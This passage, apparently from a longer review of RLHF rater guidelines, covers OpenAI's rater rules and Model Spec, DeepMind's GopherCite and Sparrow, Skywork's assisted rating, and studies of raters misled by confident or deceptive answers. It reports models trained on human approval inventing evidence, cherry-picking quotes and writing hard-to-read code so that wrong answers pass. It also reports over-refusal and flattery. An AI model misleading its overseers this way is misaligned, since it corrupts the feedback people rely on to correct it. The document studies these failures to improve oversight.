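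### The rules for ChatGPT's raters

OpenAI's next public guidelines for raters dealt mainly with political neutrality. In February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was biased, the company released the part of its guidelines that covered political and controversial topics. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) only outlines the rest of the process. OpenAI met weekly with its raters, whom it called reviewers, to answer questions and clarify the guidelines. It relied on the model to generalize from rated examples instead of writing rules for every possible request.

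The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the main instructions. On a controversial topic, ChatGPT should offer to describe several viewpoints and avoid siding with a party or judging a group as good or bad. It should generally agree to write an argument for a position unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI's example of an acceptable request was one for an argument for using more fossil fuels, which ChatGPT should write "without qualifiers".

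Conservative outlets had complained that ChatGPT refused to write that argument. According to *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023), the guidelines dated from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them in December with lessons from ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI may have added the fossil-fuel example because of the refusals, but it did not say so. If that was the reason, this revision was aimed at the overcaution that Ouyang and colleagues had feared.

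A rater can check most of these rules without researching the subject, because it is usually clear from the text whether an answer takes sides or adds a disclaimer. The rules are less useful when one of the competing viewpoints rests on a false claim. The Verge gave the example of commentators who deny that humans are causing climate change, and asked whether OpenAI should decide what counts as controversy and what counts as misinformation. A rater told to reward a neutral description of viewpoints could give full marks to an answer that leaves the false claim uncorrected.

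### The Model Spec as a rulebook for raters

In May 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, a much broader document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and for the "AI trainers" who work on RLHF. In the draft, OpenAI (2024) said it had not yet used the Spec in that form, although parts of it came from earlier RLHF documentation.

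The Spec did not rank helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI divided its guidance into broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviors, and set out a chain of command for conflicting instructions. Within the rules, a developer's instructions took precedence over a user's. This gave developers some of the control over each application that Ouyang and colleagues had wanted.

In one example from the 2024 announcement, a user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The ideal response explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is a typical cause, mentions other possibilities and advises seeing a doctor if the symptoms are frequent or severe. The bad response is "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for that drop in pressure. That diagnosis might be correct, but the response is too certain, which a rater can recognize without medical training. The same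 rater might still approve a hedged answer that contained a wrong dose.

Another example in the 2024 draft conflicts with the 2022 InstructGPT evaluation guidelines, which said models should refute false premises. A user insists that the Earth is flat after the model has explained the scientific consensus. The draft's ideal response was "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" The response marked as worse called the claim a misconception that contradicts the evidence. A rater following the 2022 guidelines would probably have preferred that response. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle because it was unsure how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

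By 2026 OpenAI was protecting truthfulness more explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a system in which a model can adjust its tone to hints from the user, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI also addressed the conflict between its rules "Do not lie" and "Be warm" by saying that a model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests. This gives a rater who can tell a comforting falsehood from a tactful truth clear grounds for choosing the truth.

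It is less clear how much OpenAI's raters still use the Spec. The 2026 account describes it as written mainly for people and lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as its readers, but not raters. OpenAI (2025) cautioned that the public version "may not include every detail", so raters may work from fuller instructions. Chalkidis found no published statement of how OpenAI prioritized competing objectives for GPT-4 or its later models.

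*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) also adapts the Spec for AI systems that judge other models' output. It reduces a 2025 version to a numbered list of short rules, including "Express uncertainty", "Be warm" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits".

### The October 2026 reorganization

OpenAI reorganized the Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version groups the guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's ability to make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, but models must still respect the company's safety boundaries,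 so this does not restore the training order of 2022. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

In the new text, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in cases that people did not fully anticipate (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or more time to think, without treating its own prediction as their decision. A rater could apply this to the toothache question by asking which answer the user would prefer after learning the correct dose. This is better than asking which answer looks more helpful, but the rater still has to know the correct dose.

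OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. If raters work from the public text, this could make stylistic exploits harder to correct, because raters would have fewer specific rules against padding. In the 2020 summarization project, people's slight preference for longer summaries was enough to push the policy to the maximum length.

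Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but criticizes many of its new examples because their answers are too obvious. In March, OpenAI had said that good examples usually involve a hard prompt near an important boundary. These are the examples most useful to raters, such as a comparison between a very helpful answer with a small error and a correct answer that barely helps.

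## Changing the question put to raters: GopherCite, Sparrow and Skywork-Reward-V2

Telling raters to put truthfulness first does little to help one who doesn't know the daily limit for paracetamol. That rater could catch a wrong limit if the answer came with a quotation from a medical website that gave the limit as eight tablets. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, changed what raters had to judge for two of its systems. Raters checked each answer from GopherCite, a question-answering model, against a quotation, and they checked whether Sparrow, a chatbot, had broken specific rules. In 2025 the AI company Skywork measured how much ratings improve when raters receive guidelines written for each comparison and tools for checking facts.

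### An answer and the quotation behind it

GopherCite answers a question with a short claim and a word-for-word quotation from a web page. It sends the question to Google Search and reads the resulting pages. A constraint on its output stops it from altering the quoted words. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had raters compare pairs of these answers. Before choosing one, raters decided separately whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported.

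Raters were to judge an answer plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, as if in conversation. They were to judge it supported if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer was not supported if the rater needed any further information or knew that the answer was false.

The two questions catch different faults. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds there and quoted a page that said so. This answer was rated supported but not plausible, because it explained nothing. Asked when the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", the model gave the date as Saturday 17 March 1977 and quoted verses that contain no date. That answer was plausible but unsupported. An exact date sounds authoritative and could easily win a general comparison, but a rater asked whether the verses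 support it can check by reading them.

The guidelines warned raters that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model that might be lying. Raters were not to look anything up, and the interface hid the page's web address so they would judge the quotation by itself. If only one answer passed both tests, they were supposed to choose it. Otherwise they could consider helpfulness, natural English and how little they had to read. That last criterion works against the preference for length that OpenAI's summarizers had amplified.

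Menick and colleagues also tested whether raters paid attention to the quotations. They took 115 factual questions with known correct answers and changed only the text shown as evidence.

| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
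| The paragraph that people had picked as containing the answer | 83.5% |

The answers were right in every row, so raters must have been responding to the evidence. GopherCite's own answers passed both tests 80% of the time on these questions and 67% of the time on requests for explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five.

Surface features mattered more when the researchers dropped the question about support. To compare GopherCite with Reddit users, they merged each claim and quotation into a single piece of text and asked raters only about plausibility and overall preference. The guidelines for this comparison favored "convincing" answers and, up to a point, detailed ones. Menick and colleagues report that raters now often based their preferences on an answer's structure rather than its content. The missing question may not be the whole explanation, because the Reddit answers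 were also longer and written by people.

### Why the two tests decide less as the model improves

The rule that a passing answer beats a failing one keeps style out of the decision only when the two answers get different results. If each answer passes both tests with probability *p*, independently of the other, the share of comparisons that the rule settles is

$$2p(1-p)$$

If two answers pass or fail independently, exactly one of them passes in 50% of pairs when half of all answers pass, 32% when 80% pass and 18% when 90% pass. The true shares are probably lower, because two answers to the same easy question tend to pass together. On the factual questions, the version of GopherCite trained only to imitate approved answers passed about half the time on its first attempt. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts raised that to 80%.

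As the model learns to pass both tests, raters decide more of the comparisons by general preference, which a persuasive style can still influence. To keep the effect of the original two tests, a developer would have to keep finding questions that the model gets wrong or add new tests.

The reward model also learned mainly from preferences. It was trained to predict both which answer raters preferred and whether each answer would pass both tests. Of its 33,242 comparisons, 5,817 came from a fact-checking dataset that the researchers had converted automatically. In some of these, the same answer appeared once with a genuine quotation and once with random sentences. Only the evidence differed, so the reward model could not use the answer's style to tell the two apart.

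### Choosing super raters

DeepMind changed its raters along with the question. It used a crowdsourcing platform to recruit people who lived in the UK, spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 of them judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To become a "super rater", a candidate had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility, on support and on overall preference, excluding ties. Only 24 passed. After three more rounds the pool had 113 members, who supplied all the human ratings used in training.

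The exam had only 20 comparisons, so someone who agreed with the researchers on 75% of preferences in the long run would still get at least 17 right about 23% of the time. Someone guessing between two answers would do so about once in 800 attempts. The exam therefore excluded careless raters well but was less good at separating strong raters from fairly good ones, and the pool's true agreement rate was probably somewhat below the 85% threshold.

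This kind of selection can remove a bias that most of the crowd shares, but not one that the researchers also share. It also makes the effect of the new question harder to isolate. The raters who approved only 3.5% of correct answers with random quotations were super raters, and an unselected crowd might have approved more.

The super raters also judged the final answers to the factual questions, so nostalgebraist's objection to using the same people for training and testing applies to the 80% figure too. For the Reddit questions, Menick and colleagues used new raters screened with four easy practice questions. The 67% figure is lower, but the Reddit questions were also harder, so the difference doesn't measure how much GopherCite had adapted to its own raters.

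### Supported answers that are false

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

These questions come from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Raters evaluated the same GopherCite answers in two ways. They found 59.3% of answers plausible and supported when they saw the claim with its quotation, but only 22.4% truthful when they saw the claim alone beside a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers. Even if all the truthful answers were also supported, 36.9% of answers passed both of GopherCite's tests but were false.

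On TruthfulQA, GopherCite's answers were truthful 22.4% of the time, down from 31.0% for Gopher, the model DeepMind built it from. Part of the drop is because TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, and GopherCite almost always attempted an answer. Its answers were informative 96.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for Gopher. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was nearly the same, at 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite.

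The raters' comments suggested that they knew the claims about energy drinks were not literally true, and the guidelines told them to reject any answer they knew to be false. But neither the practice material nor the researchers' quality checks included slogans or claims about fictional firemen. More specific guidelines and examples should help with such cases, because the raters already had the knowledge they needed.

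A harder problem with requiring a quotation is that an honest answer may have nothing to cite. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, while the false answer can be supported by quoting the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues concluded that the format encouraged raters to misread the instructions. It can also train the policy to favor a false claim with a source over a true one without.

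The toothache answer shows where a model could exploit raters. If the fuller answer says twelve tablets and its quotation says eight, a rater will reject it. If GopherCite has found a page that wrongly says twelve, the rater will probably approve it. The guidelines for rating answers from Wikipedia told raters to assume that the encyclopedia was always correct, and raters who could not see a page's address or search for another source had little chance of catching a bad page. Selective quotation causes a similar problem, because a single study may support a claim and the rater will not learn that several later studies failed to reproduce its result.

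GopherCite can also decline to answer when its best attempt gets a low score from the reward model. Declining about a third of the questions raised the share of passing answers from 80% to 90% on the factual set and from 67% to 80% on the Reddit set. This filter is unlikely to catch errors that raters approve of, because the reward model has learned to give high scores to answers containing them.

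### Sparrow's written rules

Sparrow used the same two questions about plausibility and support, and DeepMind added 23 rules for the chatbot's behavior, based on research into harmful language and advice from experts. The rules included bans on threats, hateful or insulting comments, and pretending to be human.

In ordinary conversations, raters chose the best of several replies, some with evidence from the internet and some without, and DeepMind used these choices to train a preference model. In other conversations, raters received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had. DeepMind used these judgments to train a separate rule model, which estimates whether a reply breaks a particular rule. It then used both models' scores to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning.

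Asking raters to provoke rule breaches produces examples that ordinary rating would seldom contain. A chatbot might go through hundreds of conversations about cooking or football without claiming to have a body. In an exchange published by DeepMind, a user asks Sparrow whether it would go to space, and it replies that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere. A rater needs no expertise to tell whether that reply breaks the rule against posing as a human, and a charming tone doesn't change the answer.

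DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that raters who tried to trick the trained Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. Raters found Sparrow's answers to factual questions plausible and supported 78% of the time. DeepMind did not ask raters whether the answers were correct, because even experts find that difficult to verify.

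The 8% figure measures how often people found a breach of a listed rule, so it doesn't cover faults outside the list. Reinforcement learning can also try far more replies than a group of raters can provoke. The rule model was trained on what raters had drawn out of earlier versions, so a new way of breaking a rule might not resemble anything in its training data.

Separate rules make revision easier. When a developer reverses the priority of truthfulness and helpfulness, some old comparisons have the wrong winner. Adding a rule about flattery would require raters to collect examples of it, but the existing judgments about threats and insults would still be valid.

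Rules can also encourage the overcaution that Ouyang and colleagues feared, since a refusal breaks no rule about harmful advice. The preference model counteracts this because raters tend to choose useful replies. But it also brings back the general preference that the rules were meant to supplement, along with whatever raters happen to find appealing.

The rules missed some problems entirely. Sparrow still invented facts and sometimes wandered off topic. It could also follow the rules in every conversation and still show a bias across many of them. For example, a rater reading one story about a male surgeon would have no reason to object, even if the chatbot made nearly every surgeon male. DeepMind called its rules preliminary and said a better set would need input from experts and affected groups.

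### What guidelines and search tools added at Skywork

Neither DeepMind project measured how much each change to the rating task contributed. Skywork came closer in an experiment on reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as part of a project to clean up 40 million existing comparisons. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across a set of public benchmarks, then added comparisons that raters had checked under one of three setups and trained the model again.

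| What raters had | Score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Language models wrote the descriptions and guidelines separately for each comparison. These covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good answer, and how to decide between the two answers. People who reviewed 500 of them rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

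Under the full protocol, raters had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts. For programming tasks, they had a language model run the code. They could also consult AI assistants on other matters, but they could not rely entirely on a model and made the final judgment themselves.

The same raters worked under all three setups, so differences between people cannot explain the gains. Each setup used a different set of comparisons so that raters would not remember their earlier choices. The sets had a similar mix of task types, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

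The gain of 0.4 from rating without guidance is smaller than the difference that the choice of comparisons alone could produce, so it may not be a real improvement. Guidelines added another 0.7, which is only just larger than that difference. The full protocol added a further 2.1, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of comparisons. But the protocol also included detailed instructions for each type of task, so the gain may not all come from the tools. If raters worked through the setups in that order, practice may also have helped.

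The experiment covers only the first of eight rounds in the project's human-assisted stage, because repeating the whole process for each setup would have taken too long. Language models were useful to raters as tools, but in a related test from the same round, having them filter the comparisons without human help added just 0.1 points.

Language models can still influence the result when a person makes the final choice. If the models that write the guidelines tend to list thoroughness among the qualities users want, every rater who follows them will lean toward longer answers, so an error in the guidelines biases all the raters in the same way. To save time, Liu and colleagues also had language models mark many answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect before raters saw them. Raters still read the answers, but one in a hurry may accept the model's verdict. The researchers acknowledge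 that their structured protocol leaves less room for individual judgment and may miss minority preferences.

### What a benchmark score can't show

The benchmarks test whether a reward model gives the highest score to the best of two or more answers. One uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. Several others use mathematics, programming or knowledge questions with known solutions, where looking things up and running code should help most. About three-quarters of the comparisons in Skywork's collection had a reasonably objective answer, so the gains might be smaller for tone or personal advice.

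RM-Bench is the benchmark closest to the problem of exploits. Its hardest questions pair a correct but plain answer with a wrong one in a more attractive style. An earlier Skywork reward model chose correctly 49.3% of the time, which is about chance, and a new model of the same size reached 86.5%. This large improvement can't be credited to the raters' tools alone, because the score is for the finished model, which was trained on 26 million selected comparisons.

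The three-way experiment therefore shows that better-equipped raters produce a reward model that predicts preferences and correct answers more accurately. Because it compared the three rating setups only by benchmark scores, it does not show that the reward model would withstand a policy trained against it. Skywork tested its finished models in RLHF separately.

Benchmark answers are fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training moves toward whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, perhaps because raters never had to judge that kind of fault. This would barely affect its accuracy on a benchmark. But if a developer uses it to pick the highest-scoring of *N* answers, and an overrated answer always wins, the chance of ending up with one is

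$$1 - 0.999^N$$

That is 6% with 64 answers and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further because it makes the overrated answers more common.

GopherCite's results include a mild example of selection by a reward model lowering scores on one of the questions put to raters. When Menick and colleagues let the reward model choose from more and more of the trained policy's answers to the Reddit questions, raters found a smaller share of the chosen answers plausible.

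## Can trained raters see the error? Experiments with misleading answers

Retraining raters can only remove an exploit if raters who know what to look for can find it in the time allowed. After a few examples, most people could spot a padded paragraph, but fewer would notice an invented quotation in a confidently written argument about a long story they have three minutes to read.

### Which errors a warning can expose

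Length, flattery and formatting are visible in the answer, so a rater who has been warned about them can look for them without researching the subject. Without a warning, raters tend to reward these features. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that models trained to imitate human judgments favor longer answers.

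Raters can notice a feature of an answer without knowing whether it is a fault. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines Compar:IA, a French site where the public votes on chatbot answers. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). The formatting may have won votes, or those models may have written better answers, and the votes alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Guidelines on formatting therefore have to describe when a list is useful and when it is decoration.

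Other errors are hidden, so raters need a source, a calculation or expert knowledge to find them. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) measured rater agreement on two kinds of error in summaries, using a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Agreement was 0.56 on errors that add something the source doesn't contain, but only 0.19 on errors that distort something it does contain. An added name doesn't appear in the source, but if a summary reverses who sued whom, both names do, and the rater has to reread the sentence. All the raters had passed a qualification test of three real tasks, so basic screening had not solved the problem. Some of the difference could also come from how common each kind of error was.

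When errors are hidden, a warning can make raters stricter without making them better at telling right from wrong. Suppose raters accept 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones when both sound confident. After a warning about confident tone, they accept 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. They approve fewer errors, but correct answers still have only a 10-point advantage, so training rewards accuracy about as weakly as before. Training also rewards a less confident tone, which the model can adopt by hedging. Raters who learned to check the facts might instead accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

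### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how an answer's tone affects the errors raters mark. They gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked raters recruited online to mark the errors in each answer. Their guidelines asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked some of the answers themselves.

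| Style of the answer | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught fewer than one in ten in those answers, though they may have caught more than half in the cautious ones. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per style if they divided them evenly, so their percentages are uncertain by several points. That uncertainty is too small to explain the 22-point gap between their figure and the raters' for the assertive answers.

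The raters were paying attention. In an earlier part of the project, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. But raters also marked these responses as factually wrong more often, although the guidelines asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and that it affects how they judge each error. A confident tone could create a good impression before the rater has checked anything.

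Listing the errors to look for did seem to change what raters valued. Raters who had just checked for the listed errors gave overall quality scores that followed those errors more closely than a separate group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist made raters think about those errors. But each rater in the first group made both judgments, so a general impression could have influenced both. Either way, raters can't penalize an error they haven't found, even with a checklist.

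Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68), so a model trained on those scores could get higher ones by sounding more confident. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

### Wrong answers that raters accepted more often after RLHF

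In Hosking's experiment, the researchers told the models to sound confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training alone would teach a model to get wrong answers past raters.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage with two possible answers. It chose one and wrote an argument for it. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and raters had 10 minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could count how often raters approved something wrong.

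The raters had more preparation than many people who do this work. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had them first judge 10 practice arguments. They dropped those who were very inaccurate or who blindly agreed with the model, which left 35. The programming raters were students experienced in Python, and 10 of 20 remained after a similar trial. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

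The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they used an automatic reward for programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

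| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall, raters' approval of the trained models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer.

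Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so averaging over a larger pool of similar raters would not have removed the problem. The raters' effort did not drop. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

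The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, chose real passages selectively and argued more consistently for the wrong answer. In one case, a model supported a false claim about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that a rater wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

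As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Accuracy improved, and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did from models trained on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem was mainly what the imperfect rewards measured, rather than the training method.

Some of these tricks might fail if raters were warned about them. A rater who knows that a model invents quotations could search the passage for the quoted words, or software could do it. This check would expose invented quotations, but not genuine ones taken out of context. The raters had practiced using the interface and doing the task, but they had not been taught the trained models' particular tricks, and the researchers did not vary raters' ability or time. Their results therefore don't show how much a warning or a longer deadline would have helped.

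### The re-examination of the reading experiment

Three researchers later inspected the project's code and reran part of it. They agreed that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people, but concluded that Wen and colleagues were wrong to call their method "a standard RLHF pipeline".

During reinforcement learning, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it rated between 86% and 89% of them insufficient. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't recognize it, and the easiest way for the policy to raise its score was to sound convincing. When the researchers retrained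 the policy with the original code, it chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then corrected the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now increased together during training, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

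The correction changed several things at once, so the researchers ran another version with the new model and instructions but the old cuts to the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell was gone. Restoring the full passages explains the large gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to end the original pattern. The new instructions also described a system for marking quotations that matched the story word for word, which would make invented evidence less effective.

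The original team replied that the limits were deliberate. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and they argued that many developers also have to shorten what their models read. They said they had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive human raters. These are reasonable grounds for studying weak supervision, but the paper did not explain the cuts to its readers. A real rater with three minutes can look up at least one claim in the passage, which a reward model cannot do without the passage.

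Screened and paid raters accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, and this result still holds despite the criticism because the code problems don't alter the raters' judgments. The experiments also show that a policy can learn to mislead people even when its training reward comes from a reward model or a pair of automatic tests. But the reading results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect this large, because the training setup strongly favored persuasion over accuracy.

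The re-examination involved no human raters, so the researchers didn't measure whether people would accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They also didn't rerun the other reading experiment, although its reward model had the same blind spot.

The programming result is less seriously weakened. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read, but the three researchers doubted that this explained most of the effect. The programming reward also matched the raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters.

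The dispute suggests that developers revising rater instructions should check what information the reward model receives before blaming the raters. DeepMind's GopherCite raters responded strongly to the quality of the evidence shown with an answer. A reward model trained on such judgments without access to the evidence can only predict them from the answer's wording, however well the raters were trained.

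### When users prefer the less useful assistant

A rater can also misjudge an assistant by valuing ease over results. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI model. For the first brief, about half used a version that asked them to specify their goals and break down the task before it wrote a draft. This group produced better briefs but rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale than the group that used the ordinary version.

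The low ratings were partly fair. The planning version took 27.8 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 minutes for the comparison version, and its users found the work more demanding. They knew how much time and effort they had spent, but never saw the brief they would have written without the planning questions. Independent raters who read the finished briefs could judge the result but not the effort. If a developer used the helpfulness ratings as a reward, the policy would probably learn to stop asking the planning questions.

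The size of the improvement is uncertain. An AI judge scored the planned briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, while human raters who read 52 of the first briefs found a difference of 0.44 points. Kewenig and colleagues had removed the formatting for the AI judge after finding that layout affected its scores. The human raters saw the original formatting, with more headings in the planned briefs, so their scores may include some of the same bias. But the planned briefs gained most in human ratings of how feasible their recommendations were, which headings alone are unlikely to explain. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

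Raters can't reliably detect flattery by judging the finished work, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared assistants that gave people flattering or objective feedback on their writing and found no detectable difference in the quality of the final drafts, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small effect. A rater would have had little chance of identifying the flattering assistant from the drafts alone, but could have looked for empty praise in the conversations.

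### Feedback and AI critics

People may need to find out when they were wrong before they become more careful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared assistants with good, mixed and poor records. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, how persuasive an assistant was depended on its record. Without that feedback, all three shifted participants' confidence toward the assistant's position by about the same amount, between 43 and 46 percentage points. Participants without feedback reported that the assistant with the good record was wrong less often than the others, but their final opinions didn't reflect this.

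These participants were not professional raters, but the result suggests that training on specific examples with reliable verdicts works better than a general reminder to be skeptical. Researchers can easily supply those verdicts when the errors are visible. If the errors are hidden, someone must first do the slow checking that raters don't have time for, and the verdicts will be wrong wherever that person misses an error.

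Developers have also tried giving raters a second model that points out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who saw the model's critiques found more flaws in about the same time and gave the answers lower scores. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though raters also found more serious ones. The critiques helped raters a great deal in finding missing information but only modestly in finding inaccuracies, which are often harder to see. The critique model had learned from the same group of raters, so it could have learned to miss the same flaws they did.

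*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI later trained to criticize code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. They identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code.

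The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have judged correctly. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Both projects used much weaker models than those available in 2026. Newer critics should find more errors, but they also have to check the output of more capable policies. Skywork's 2025 experiment is more recent evidence for assisted rating, but it measured the improvement only on fixed benchmarks. A policy trained on assisted ratings would still be rewarded for any error that both the rater and the critic miss.

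### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies retrained raters on a known exploit and then trained a policy again on their new judgments. Wen and colleagues tested raters after the policy had changed but didn't use their judgments for further training. The critique studies helped raters find more errors but didn't test whether a policy would then behave better. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project did train new policies on ratings from better-trained people, but it also changed the guidelines, the models and the task.

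A direct test would start with a policy that has learned a specific exploit, such as supporting wrong answers with invented quotations. Researchers would randomly divide similar raters into two groups and teach only one group to recognize the exploit. Both groups would judge the same outputs with the same deadline, and the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. They would then train two copies of the policy in the same way, one against each reward model, on questions with known answers.

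If the lesson worked, the policy trained on the warned group's ratings would invent fewer quotations and give more correct answers. A fall in invented quotations alone would not show that the lesson worked, because the policy might have switched to genuine quotations taken out of context. Those would still persuade a rater who had learned only to check whether the words appear in the passage.

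## Replacing or widening the rater pool

A developer can also keep the rating task the same and replace the raters or add many more. This approach assumes that the policy has learned the tastes of particular people and will be less able to exploit a different or larger group. It can reduce exploitation of individual raters' quirks, but a larger pool can make errors that raters share slightly easier to exploit.

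### The three parts of a rating

Suppose rater *j* gives answer *a* the score

$$x_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a)$$

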